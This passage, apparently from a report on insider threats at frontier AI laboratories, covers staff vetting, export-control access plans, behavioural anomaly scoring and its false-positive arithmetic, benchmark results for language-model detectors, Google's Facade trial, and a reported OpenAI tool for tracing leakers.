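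A laboratory probably could not vet its employees adequately on its own. A capable state can supply a recruit with a real degree, a real work history and references who will vouch for them. A company that checked all of these would find nothing wrong, whereas a counterintelligence agency might already know that one of the references is an intelligence officer. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun hiring from US intelligence for this purpose. These hires know how spy services recruit, but they can't bring their former agencies' files with them.

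The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with sharing threat intelligence and improving data-center security, so the agencies could comply without vetting any laboratory employees. The memorandum doesn't specify what the help would consist of or give companies a legal right to it. The deadline passed in early October 2026, apparently without any public announcement that an agency had begun to vet a laboratory's staff.

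### Technology control plans

Export law already obliges companies in other industries to grade their employees' access. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee, this legally counts as an export to that person's country. Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities manage the risk with a technology control plan, which is a set of written procedures for who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. According to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article, the Commerce Department expects such a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

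In June 2026, the Commerce Department gave AI laboratories a sudden reason to care about vetting and tiered access. It told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but it could impose similar ones on a later model.

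The article proposes that laboratories adapt the technology control plan and scale vetting to the harm each person's access could cause. Most employees would need only a check of their status and a search of screening lists. People who query unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, would undergo a review of their ties to certain countries, including regular travel, continuing contacts, and business or financial links. The few employees who could move model weights or disable a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, and the laboratory would judge them by criteria adapted from the government's SEAD 4 guidelines.

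Unlike the SL5 draft, the Just Security proposal would trigger closer vetting of anyone who uses an unreleased model, including the researcher in the example, because a model can produce controlled information on request even if no stored file contains it. A record of opened files would miss such information, so the article also recommends that laboratories log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer.

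A plan of this kind would still leave large gaps. Export law governs what reaches foreign persons, so it gives a laboratory no reason to restrict a US citizen who might take a training method to an American rival. The plan also can't settle every case involving foreign staff. Chinese nationals have no license exception like the one for citizens of some partner countries, so a laboratory must apply for a separate license for each of them and keep them away from the controlled work while it waits. Just Security still prefers this plan to excluding foreigners, which could push them toward foreign competitors.

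### California's disclosure rule

Most leading US laboratories have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act limits employers' ability to investigate people secretly. According to Just Security, the act applies when an employer obtains an investigative report on a person from a third party. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing and get the person's written authorization. The person also has the right to request a copy of the report.

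Telling an applicant about a background check and sharing the report can undermine counterintelligence. If a laboratory hires a firm to find out whether an applicant has hidden ties to a foreign spy service, the disclosure alerts the applicant to the investigation, and the report may reveal which contacts the firm discovered and how. A real spy could pass this information to the service, which could then prepare its next candidate more carefully. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He said that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate."

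The objection is serious, but disclosure also protects innocent people, who will be the great majority of those investigated. If a firm confuses someone with another person of the same name, that person can correct the mistake only if they learn of it.

Just Security suggests two ways around the problem. Congress could override the disclosure rules for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs and leave the rest of the law in place. Alternatively, the government could do the sensitive checks under NSPM-11, keep its findings and send the laboratory only a recommendation about access. The second option would protect intelligence sources, but an applicant turned away on a secret recommendation would have little chance to challenge it, and the laboratory could not judge the evidence itself.

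### What laboratories have done

OpenAI tightened its access rules in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), citing the Financial Times, described a practice called "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project may see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI used tenting while developing its o1 model. It also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, vetted staff more strictly, blocked internal systems from the internet by default and physically isolated some of them.

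Tenting slowed work and made it harder for teams to collaborate. One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing", although the company later learned to admit people to particular projects without opening others. Compartmentation depends on this precision because, if the rules are too coarse, managers must either block useful work or give someone far more access than the job needs.

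More recent reporting suggests that OpenAI only partly compartmentalized its work. According to a Reuters report that AsiaOne carried in November 2026, the company had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, in addition to the shared code repository. OpenAI said it had since restricted access to sensitive work. The earlier and later accounts are compatible, because a company can guard a few projects closely while leaving much else open, and some of the employees' complaints dated from before late 2022.

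AI tools can make such openness more dangerous. The engineer charged over the hidden recorder had allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. An assistant that can search everything an employee is allowed to read saves a spy a lot of time, so permissions that were acceptable when searching was slow may now be too broad. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that, after the arrest, researchers argued that AI companies needed tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

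OpenAI had already begun to respond. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, the executive in charge of securing its internal systems, moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. In November the company announced a further security sprint with outside researchers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks competition limits such efforts because AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A monopolist would face less of that pressure, but it might still worry about losing its lead if it slowed down.

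The industry's public promises are less specific than the SL5 draft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One common element is security to keep unauthorized people from obtaining model weights. Such a promise does not cover a researcher who gives a rival a training method they were authorized to know.

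The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, goes somewhat further in its recommendations on insiders. Its *Issue Brief* advises firms to give each person the least access they need, require two or more administrators for critical tasks, and monitor users for unusual behavior. The forum drew these practices partly from its members' published policies and from talks with their security experts. The brief doesn't show how consistently any one company follows them.

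Outside estimates suggest that laboratories are well short of SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels. A speaker in the undated FAR.AI talk *Security* guessed that most leading laboratories were moving from the second level to the third, with a few perhaps starting on the fourth. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, says that, on the current path, laboratories will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. A laboratory could therefore gain a decisive lead while its defenses against insiders were still designed for much weaker opponents.

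## Scoring employees' computer activity, and the false alarms that follow

Vetting and access rules determine who may open a secret file. To judge whether someone with permission is opening it for work or to pass it to a rival, a security team has to look at how employees use their access. A large company's computers record far more actions than people could review, so user-behavior analytics software learns how each person normally uses computer systems and scores departures from that pattern. Analysts can then concentrate on the highest scores.

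Nearly everyone the software watches is innocent, and innocent people often do unusual things at work, such as changing projects, rushing to meet deadlines and covering for sick colleagues. Software that is right about 99% of innocent employees can still flag ten of them for every leaker, so its value depends heavily on its false-alarm rate.

### From log entries to an alert

When someone signs in, opens a document, queries a database or sends an email, a computer usually logs which account did it, when, and from which machine. Monitoring software condenses these logs into features, which are numbers that describe a person's day or work session, such as how many files they opened or how long they were active at night. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, 2025) used 35 features for each session.

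The software also needs a baseline, an estimate of what is normal for each person. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, keep a running average in which the latest count has a weight of 8%:

$$\mu_t = 0.08\,x_{t-1} + 0.92\,\mu_{t-1}.$$

If each period is a day, $x_{t-1}$ is yesterday's count of, say, files opened, and $\mu_t$ is the average to which the software compares today's count, $x_t$. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the deviation is

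$$B_t = \frac{|x_t-\mu_t|}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the usual spread of the person's counts. A deviation of 3 means that today's count is three times the usual spread away from the average.

Comparing employees only with their own past activity can raise false alarms when a whole team gets busy, so developers of these systems often add a comparison with colleagues in similar jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer opens 85 files in one day and is active for 90 minutes after 10 p.m.

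| Feature | Today | Own average (spread) | Deviation from own past | Team average (spread) | Deviation from team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files opened | 85 | 40 (10) | 4.5 | 60 (20) | 1.25 |
| Minutes active after 10 p.m. | 90 | 30 (20) | 3.0 | 50 (40) | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 7.5 | | 2.25 |

The day looks very unusual for the engineer but fairly ordinary for the team. If the software averages the two totals, the anomaly score is about 4.9. With a threshold of 5, there is no alert, although the engineer's own history alone would have triggered one. The same numbers could mean that the peer comparison prevented a false alarm, because the whole team was preparing a release, or that it hid a theft, because the engineer was collecting files for a rival.

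The software then updates the baseline, so someone who moves to a busier job does not trigger alerts forever. Under the formula above, the engineer's average rises from 40 files to 43.6.

Someone also has to choose the threshold score at which an employee is flagged. Kausar and colleagues start ordinary staff at 4.24 and administrators at 5.44, on their own scale, because administrators' routine work looks more alarming. They raise a person's threshold slightly after a false alarm and lower it after a confirmed incident. The higher threshold for administrators reduces false alarms but also makes them harder to flag, and in an AI laboratory they may be the people who could do the most damage.

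When a score passes the threshold, the software sends an alert to an analyst, who looks for an innocent explanation. The analyst might check the person's role, team and current projects. Opening another team's file would look normal if the two teams were working together, and less so if they had never had any contact.

Google has automated much of this check. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that the company has used since 2018. The system estimates whether an employee would be expected to open a particular document, and mostly ignores how many documents they open. It represents an employee by the people they work with, using shared meetings, code reviews, managers and budget units. It represents a document by the people who have opened it before. A neural network converts each description into a list of numbers, and the anomaly score measures how far apart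 the two lists are.

Google had too few known thefts to train the network on, so its engineers created artificial mismatches by pairing one employee's profile with a document that a different employee had opened. The network learned to distinguish these from real events. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that, under idealized conditions, this training ranks events by

$$\frac{P(a,c)}{P(a)\,P(c)},$$

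where $a$ is the action and $c$ the employee's context. The ratio shows how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance, and the lowest ratios are the most suspicious. A rarely opened document is therefore not suspicious in itself, but it becomes so when someone with no connection to its usual readers opens it. This can expose the theft of a single design document, which a count of files would miss.

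### How many of the people flagged are leakers

Precision is the share of flagged people who are in fact leakers. It depends partly on the base rate, $b$, which is the share of staff who are leakers before any test. It also depends on the detector's recall, $r$, the share of leakers it flags, and on its false-positive rate, $f$, the share of innocent people it flags. Flagged leakers make up a share $br$ of the staff, and flagged innocent people a share $(1-b)f$. Dividing the flagged leakers by everyone flagged gives Bayes' rule:

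$$\text{precision} = \frac{br}{br+(1-b)f}.$$

Suppose a laboratory has 3,000 employees, three of whom are leakers, and its software detects 90% of leakers. On average, the software flags 2.7 of the three. The number of innocent employees it also flags depends on its false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Leakers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 | 150 | 2% |
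| 1% | 2.7 | 30 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 3 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 90% |

Catching more leakers would hardly improve these odds. With a false-positive rate of 1%, software that caught all three leakers would still have a precision of only 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision almost sixfold.

Three leakers among 3,000 people is also a high base rate. The hypothetical laboratory in the earlier vetting example had a yearly risk of one in 10,000 per person, which would mean 0.3 leakers a year in a staff of 3,000. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the system would flag more than 100 innocent people for each leaker it caught, a precision of about 0.9%.

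The table assumes that the software scores each person once, but most systems produce new scores every day. If the 1% false-positive rate is per day instead of per person, 3,000 innocent employees generate about 30 false alarms a day, or 7,500 in a year of 250 working days. If each day's errors were independent, 92% of innocent employees would trigger at least one alert during the year. In practice the errors probably cluster on people with unusual jobs, so fewer people would be flagged, but some of them repeatedly. A low false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the study specifies whether it is per event, per day or per person.

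The same arithmetic has long been a problem for lie detectors. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered 10,000 employees, including ten spies, and assumed a more accurate polygraph than the evidence supported. With a sensitive setting, eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail the test, so only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. With a strict setting, the number of loyal employees who fail drops to 39, but the test catches only two spies. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a test because almost everyone is innocent. The strict setting classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly even though it misses eight of the ten spies.

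The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. It advised that, if agencies used the test at all, a failed result should be grounds only for a detailed investigation, not for action against the employee. It also noted that doctors can follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. With computer monitoring, an analyst can often follow up by finding out what happened to a file. An anomaly score can therefore be useful even if most of the people it flags are innocent, as long as the laboratory has time to investigate them and doesn't treat the score as evidence of guilt.

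### What sequence models and language models add

Daily counts leave out the order of events. Copying files, compressing them and moving the result to a cloud folder might each be routine, but in sequence they could be preparations for a theft. To take order into account, Elbasheer and Akinfaderin trained a transformer, a type of sequence model, to reproduce innocent users' sessions accurately. A large error in reproducing a new session is a sign that it differs from the sessions used in training. A second algorithm determines which errors are large enough to flag.

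*Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) attributes a weakness of this approach to the logs, which consist of long periods of inactivity interrupted by short bursts of activity. A model that learns to reproduce them therefore uses much of its capacity on the inactive periods.

Language models can combine records that older software handles separately, such as sign-ins, file transfers and support tickets, and can explain why an event looks suspicious. This could help most with false alarms. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), fixed rules and trained models still produce far more false alarms than analysts can review. The paper argues that telling an attack from unusual but legitimate work requires reasoning about the person's role, their current task and the data involved. It proposes AI agents that would learn what is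 normal for each user and role across an organization.

In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) divided the work between two language models. The first gave each group of ten events 17 risk scores between 0 and 1, for example for access to sensitive files or activity outside normal hours. The second read the scores in order and labeled each group malicious or benign. This worked considerably better than asking one model to judge the raw logs, but it still produced a great many false alarms.

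### Tests on simulated companies

Most published tests use simulated logs from a fictional company. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT division created the standard dataset, which comes in several versions. Version r4.2 simulates 1,000 employees over about a year and a half from January 2010. Seventy of them are malicious, including some who upload data to WikiLeaks and resign, and others who take data to a competitor. Song and Zheng (2025), in *INSIGHT-LLM*, count 7,316 abnormal activities among 32,770,222, or about one in 4,500.

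The CERT data is synthetic, as Elbasheer and Akinfaderin say, but Song and Zheng mistakenly describe it as "real-world", and Kausar and colleagues also call it real. The mistake matters because simulated employees are more predictable than real ones. CERT's designers generated innocent behavior by random sampling, and Kantchelian and colleagues warn that tests on such data may understate the false alarms a large company would face. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) cites an experiment in which existing detection methods did markedly worse on a newer simulation with more varied behavior. The r4.2 version also has an unrealistically high proportion of malicious employees, at 70 in every 1,000.

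Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with F1, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Kausar and colleagues calculated it for people (the "actor level") on a subset of r4.2 with 252 users. Their baseline system flagged all the insiders but produced 79.7 false positives a day. A revised system that required at least two kinds of evidence before confirming an alert reduced this to 6.3 a day. Its precision was 0.576 and its recall 0.814, which raised F1 from 0.491 to 0.675. Removing the evidence from email lowered F1 only to 0.671.

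That is a large improvement, but it would still be a poor result for a laboratory. If the subset contained all 70 insiders, the figures correspond to catching 57 of them and wrongly flagging 42 of 182 innocent people over the whole period. On an average day, the system flagged about 4% of the innocent users with recorded activity. At that rate, a laboratory of 3,000 would get about 125 false alarms a day.

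Another detector in the same comparison produced only 0.42 false positives a day, but it detected only about 3% of the insiders, for an F1 of 0.031. It converted each day's features into a short text description and used a small language model to look for outliers. Kausar and colleagues trained it on a smaller sample than the others, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it shows that a detector can easily avoid false alarms by detecting almost nobody.

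Requiring more evidence also delays detection. In a separate simulation with 42 staff, eight of them malicious, the two-evidence requirement and other safeguards reduced confirmed false alarms from 33.7 per run to 0.2, but raised the average time to detection from about 20 simulation steps to 53. A monopolist could not easily accept that delay, because it needs to stop the leak, not just identify the leaker. Kausar and colleagues recommend blocking especially risky actions without waiting for a confirmed alert.

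Published precision figures can also look good because the test contains a large share of insiders. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin's sequence model had a precision of 99% on a test group of 100 users, 70 of them malicious. On another group of 125 users, five of them malicious, its best precision was 42%. The model caught every insider in both groups, and it wrongly flagged one of the 30 innocent users in the first and seven of the 120 in the second. Those false-positive rates are similar, so most of the fall in precision came from the smaller share of insiders. At the second rate, a workforce of 3,000 with three leakers would have about 175 innocent people flagged, and precision would be below 2%.

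Song and Zheng report a precision of 96% and a false-positive rate of 4.8% for their system, which uses a language model to combine several kinds of log data. On the full r4.2 data, a system with that false-positive rate would flag about 1.6 million innocent activities, and its precision would be under 0.5%, so the 96% must come from a much more balanced sample or a different way of averaging.

On a later version of the CERT data, the two-model system that Alghamdi and colleagues built flagged 94.5% of the malicious groups of events, and 48.6% of the groups it flagged were malicious (its precision). But 46% of all the groups in the sample were malicious, so flagging every group would have given a precision of 46% and an F1 score of 0.63, almost the same as the system's 0.64. These figures imply that the system flagged about 86% of the innocent groups. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that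 precision would be lower on a realistic stream of mostly innocent activity. They used fairly small open-weight models, and a stronger model might do much better.

Differences like these make it hard to say which method is best. The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) concludes that the inconsistent rankings across studies come more from how researchers designed their tests than from the algorithms. It also describes as unresolved whether the methods would perform as well as reported in a company where jobs change, logs are incomplete and attacks are new.

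### Language models as investigators

Flynt's OrgForge-IT benchmark, published in March 2026, tests whether language models can complete an investigation and reach a verdict. It simulates 51 days of Slack messages, code changes, emails, sign-ins and file transfers at a company. Ten models first looked for suspicious employees and then investigated them. The main scores cover two insiders, one disgruntled and one stealing data.

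Two of the models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, both had an F1 of 0.80 for their final verdicts. But in a check on records from before the insiders became active, DeepSeek wrongly flagged one of 48 innocent employees and Llama wrongly flagged 39. The final score didn't reflect this difference because the second stage cleared most of the people the first had wrongly flagged. A company using Llama would still have investigated most of its innocent employees. Flynt therefore recommends reporting the false-positive rate alongside F1.

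The benchmark also includes an employee whose account the data thief hijacks after a phone call. All ten models connected the call to the suspicious sign-in that followed, but eight still classified the account's owner as suspicious or a likely threat. The other two, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, cleared the owner on the grounds that the device was not one the owner normally used and that the owner had been working as usual that day. Some of the eight noted the same normal activity but still flagged the owner. Newer models may make this mistake less often, but a model can still correctly detect an anomaly and flag the wrong person. The test included only one such victim.

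Earlier models did much worse with isolated log entries. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o on 385 synthetic log messages, four of which showed an insider threat. Both models found all four in each of three runs, but Claude also flagged about 10% of the ordinary messages and GPT-4o about 44%. As a result, only about 9% of Claude's flags and 2% of GPT-4o's were correct. The study is weak evidence about what current AI can do, because it included only four threats and tested two models that are now long out of date.

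A good investigator could make the software's false alarms tolerable. In the 3,000-person laboratory, software with a false-positive rate of 1% flags, on average, 2.7 leakers and 30 innocent people. Suppose an AI investigator then examines each case and confirms 90% of the leakers and 10% of the innocent people as leakers. About 2.4 leakers and three innocent people remain, so precision rises from 8% to about 45%. If the investigation is cheap, the laboratory could also lower the software's threshold for flagging people and catch leakers it would otherwise miss.

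This calculation assumes that the second stage's mistakes are independent of the first's. They often won't be, because both stages may use the same logs and lack the same context. An engineer whose manager assigned them a secret project in person would look suspicious at both stages. To correct the error, the investigator would need information from outside the logs, for example from the manager, and asking for it might reveal the suspicion to other people.

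### Google's live trial

The best evidence from a working company comes from Google's test of Facade. Fifteen employees, most of them software engineers, volunteered to act as insiders for two weeks under supervision. They looked for sensitive information outside their normal area of work, using only the access they already had. One of their four kinds of target was AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. Their roughly 1,000 recorded actions were mixed in with the real activity of a company with more than 100,000 full-time employees.

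Each day Facade ranked everyone by their activity over the previous seven days, and the researchers assumed that analysts would audit the ten highest-ranked people not audited in the past week. This would have caught three or four of the 15 volunteers and missed the rest. Picking people at random would have caught about 0.02 on average, so the ranking was more than 100 times better than chance. The result assumes that analysts recognize an attacker every time they audit one, which is optimistic.

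At a false-positive rate of 0.0003%, Facade could find the single most suspicious action in the exercise, but finding most of the volunteers would have required far more alerts. Ten audits a day come to 100 to 140 over two weeks, depending on whether analysts work weekends, so only about 2% to 4% of the audits would have involved a volunteer. A few of the others might have exposed real wrongdoing. Kantchelian and colleagues report that Facade uncovered several previously unknown malicious events in its first weeks of operation, but they don't say how many real insiders it has caught since.

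Such a low hit rate can still be worthwhile for Google, since ten audits a day take little effort for a company of its size. At a laboratory with 3,000 employees, ten audits a day would cover about 0.33% of the staff, compared with 0.01% at Google, and would probably catch a larger share of insiders. Nobody has published a trial that audits such a large share of staff each day.

The trial suggests that user-behavior analytics alone would leave a monopolist far from safe. Even stopping a quarter of serious leaks in time would fall far short of the roughly nine in ten needed to meet the 5% target in the earlier example. The volunteers were also probably easier to detect than many real leakers, because they were told to look outside their own field.

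### Leaks that activity scores tend to miss

The most serious blind spot is access that fits a person's job. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade is unsuitable for detecting an employee who misuses sensitive files relevant to their own work, and that Google relies on other defenses for this. Many of the most dangerous insiders at an AI laboratory would fit that description. A researcher who develops a training method reads the relevant code and documents every day. If the researcher later gives the method to a rival, the log may contain only ordinary work. Klaus Fuchs helped design the bomb whose principle he gave to the Soviet Union, so his access would also have looked like part of his job.

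Activity scores also miss information that employees leak in conversation or from memory, so user-behavior analytics protects large files such as model weights much better than it protects ideas.

A rule that requires two suspicious signs reduces false alarms, but it misses a leak that produces only one. One of Flynt's simulated insiders carelessly put a password or access key in the description of a code change and did nothing else wrong. By design, the main detection method could not catch this, so Flynt added a separate scanner for exposed credentials. A laboratory would also need several detectors with different thresholds, and the false alarms from each would add up.

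AI agents may make the baselines less useful. Facade describes people by their meetings, code reviews and managers. An AI agent has no coworkers in this sense, and Kantchelian and colleagues regard how to describe one as an open question. As a laboratory hands more of its research to agents, more of its logged activity will come from accounts for which Facade has no adequate baseline. When an employee asks an agent to collect and summarize documents, the log may show only the agent's account, so the laboratory would also have to record who made each request and why.

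## Reading staff communications and tracing leaks with language models

A security team can use an activity score to spot an employee opening an unusual file, but it has to read staff messages to learn what the employee then told anyone about it. Employers have long been able to store their staff's email and chat, but reading it all took too many people. Language models let them do it with far fewer, and OpenAI reportedly already uses one to look for the sources of news stories.

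### From keywords to meaning

A keyword filter searches messages for listed terms, such as "confidential", a project's code name or a newspaper's email address. It is fast and cheap to run, but it does not account for meaning. It would flag "please keep the lunch plans confidential" and let through "the trick we tried on Tuesday halves the training bill", which could be a serious leak. Adding terms to the list catches more leaks, but also flags many more innocent messages. A human reader can tell which of the two messages might be a leak, but having people read everything would be far too slow and expensive.

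A language model can judge both sentences by their meaning. The software gives the model a message along with the surrounding conversation, the roles of the sender and recipient, and a description of what the laboratory considers secret. The model returns a label and a short reason, and a security officer reviews the messages it flags.

The laboratory could run this check before delivery and hold back suspicious emails, which might prevent a leak. It could also search old messages after a leak, which can only help identify the leaker. Checking before delivery is more useful to a monopolist, but every false alarm delays someone's work.

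### What a laboratory can read

Whether a laboratory may lawfully read a source is a separate matter from whether it technically can. The table covers only the second.

| Source | Can the laboratory normally read it? | Why it matters for leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Work email and chat | Yes | Shows who told what to whom |
| Documents | Yes | Contain the secrets, with a record of who could open them |
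| Meeting transcripts | Only if someone recorded the meeting | Turn speech into searchable text |
| Questions to internal AI tools | Yes | Can show what someone is trying to find out |
| Private phones and accounts | No, unless the owner hands them over | A careful leaker would use these to contact outsiders |
| Conversation at home or in public | No | A recruiter can draw out secrets without leaving a record |

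Chat is an especially rich source of staff communications at OpenAI. Everyone at the 3,000-person company constantly used the messaging app Slack to discuss their work, according to former employees cited by The Information, a technology news outlet.

Questions to AI tools are a newer source, and they can be especially revealing because people often tell a chatbot what they want and why. Cross (2026), in *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats*, reported that prosecutors alleged the engineer charged over the hidden recorder had used two AI tools to research how to build and conceal recording devices. One was a workplace productivity tool, whose records an employer could probably read. The other was allegedly a chatbot account belonging to the engineer's spouse, which an employer would not normally see because it was outside the company's systems.

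### OpenAI's leak-tracing tool

The best-documented case of a laboratory using a language model to find leakers is OpenAI's. In February 2026, The Information reported that the company's security staff had a special version of ChatGPT for this purpose. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gives it the text of news articles about the company's internal affairs. The model has access to internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. It looks for files or channels that contain the published information, then lists the people who had access to them as possible sources.

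The evidence that OpenAI uses a custom ChatGPT to find leakers is thin. Palazzolo's original report, *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, rests on a single unnamed source. The Decoder's summary includes no comment from OpenAI and says it is unclear whether the company has caught anyone this way. It also isn't known how this version differs from the standard ChatGPT. The Decoder's best guess is that it resembles an internal AI agent whose design OpenAI engineers had recently presented. Employees use that agent to analyze data by asking questions in ordinary language, and it can draw on Slack messages and Google Docs.

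The report is still plausible, because the tool would need little new technology. OpenAI's engineers had earlier built a feature that let people search Slack from ChatGPT, so the company could build a similar search for its own security team. Some customers tested the feature, but managers dropped it a few weeks before its planned release without telling the engineers why.

Little is public about whether other laboratories use AI to read staff messages. Google's Facade monitors who opens which documents, not what employees write to each other, and the US rules on using social media in security clearance decisions exclude private messages.

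A tool of this kind has two weaknesses as a defense for a monopolist. First, it needs a published text to start from. A rival or foreign state that obtains a training method has no reason to publish an article about it, so the tool is least likely to trace the leaks that would harm a monopolist most.

Second, the tool is a security risk. It has to search across all the projects that compartmentation is meant to separate, so anyone who controls it can learn about all of them. A security officer who asked it which messages discussed a certain training method could learn from the results both how the method works and who knows about it. The laboratory would therefore need to restrict and log the tool's use at least as strictly as access to the secrets.

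### From an article to nine names

Investigators have long used access lists to trace leaks. Suppose an article about a laboratory with 3,000 employees contains three secret facts.

1. The new model will be ready in March. A planning document that 400 people can open gives this date.
2. Its training run failed twice. The failures came up in a channel with 120 members.
3. The chief scientist wanted to delay it. A memo sent to 60 people records this.

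Comparing the three lists leaves nine people who had access to all three facts. An investigator could do this by hand, but finding the right files might take days, especially if the reporter had reworded everything. A language model can split the article into claims and search for passages with the same meaning, so the laboratory could have the nine names within minutes.

Even if the leaker is one of the nine suspects, an investigator who picked a name at random would be wrong eight times out of nine. The leaker may also not be on the list at all. Reporters often combine several sources, and if a different person supplied each fact, the leakers could be anyone on any of the three lists, which together contain as many as 562 people. Someone with no access to the memo could also have heard over lunch about the argument. If there is a 60% chance that the list contains the leaker, the average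 suspect has less than a 7% chance of being the leaker.

It may seem significant that as many as nine people appear on all three lists. If the laboratory had drawn up the lists at random, the expected number would be

$$3000 \times \frac{400}{3000} \times \frac{120}{3000} \times \frac{60}{3000} = 0.32.$$

But the same executives, project leaders, assistants and security staff appear on many access lists because of their jobs. The method therefore tends to name people with broad access, whatever the article is about, and a senior manager could be a suspect in nearly every leak.

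The result also depends on what the lists record. The Decoder describes the tool as showing who had access, whereas Palazzolo's summary refers to access logs, which could mean a record of who opened each file. If only 50 of the 400 people opened the planning document, a log would give a much shorter list than the permissions would. However, the log would omit someone who read the date over a colleague's shoulder.

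Broad or outdated permissions make access lists longer and less reliable. If a thousand people could look up a leaked fact, for example in research documentation kept on Slack, the list hardly narrows the search. People can also keep permissions they no longer need. OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team, in autumn 2026, and she said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports her account that the company had granted her that access for recruiting and that the IT department had not completed her request to remove it. OpenAI has not published its specific reasons. Whatever happened in this case, an access list based on such permissions would include people who no longer needed the access and had tried to give it up.

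An investigator can look for further evidence about the nine, such as who opened the memo shortly before the article appeared or who had emailed the reporter. This may help, but an innocent press officer would match both descriptions. A language model that ranks the nine by how unhappy their messages sound would provide even weaker evidence, since most employees who complain don't leak.

### Marked copies

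A laboratory can narrow such a list much further by giving each person a slightly different copy of a document. Suppose the memo has six places where either of two wordings would do, such as "begin" or "start". This allows $2^6 = 64$ versions, enough for each of the 60 recipients. If the whole memo appears online, the laboratory can identify the copy it came from.

Articles usually quote only a few sentences. If the quoted passage contains three of the six places, it reveals one of eight possible patterns, which seven or eight of the 60 recipients would share. The laboratory can then check which of the nine suspects on the earlier list have that pattern. If it assigned the versions at random and the leaker is on the list, each of the eight innocent suspects has about a one in eight chance of sharing the leaker's pattern. On average one of them will match, and there is about a one in three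 chance that none will.

Language models make it easy to produce marked copies of a memo, because they can reword it 60 times without changing its meaning. A leaker can remove the marks just as easily by asking a model to paraphrase the text before passing it on. Two recipients who compare their copies would also see the differences. A mark survives paraphrasing only if it is in the facts. A laboratory could tell one group that a launch is planned for 12 March and another that it is planned for 14 March, then see which date appears in the press. But staff would then be working from false information, so the method is practical only for details that nobody relies on.

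Marked copies help only if the laboratory distributed them before the leak, so they can't identify the source of an article based on an unmarked memo. A mark also shows which copy leaked but not who leaked it. Someone might have photographed a colleague's screen or taken a printout from a desk, and a leaker who knew about the marks could deliberately use a colleague's copy.

### What it would cost to read everything

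The cost of reading all of a laboratory's messages depends mostly on how much context the model gets with each one. Let $N$ be the number of employees, $m$ the messages each writes per working day, $k$ the number of tokens the model reads per message (a token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word), $D$ the number of working days in a year, and $P$ the price in dollars per million tokens. The yearly cost is

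$$\frac{N \times m \times k \times D \times P}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

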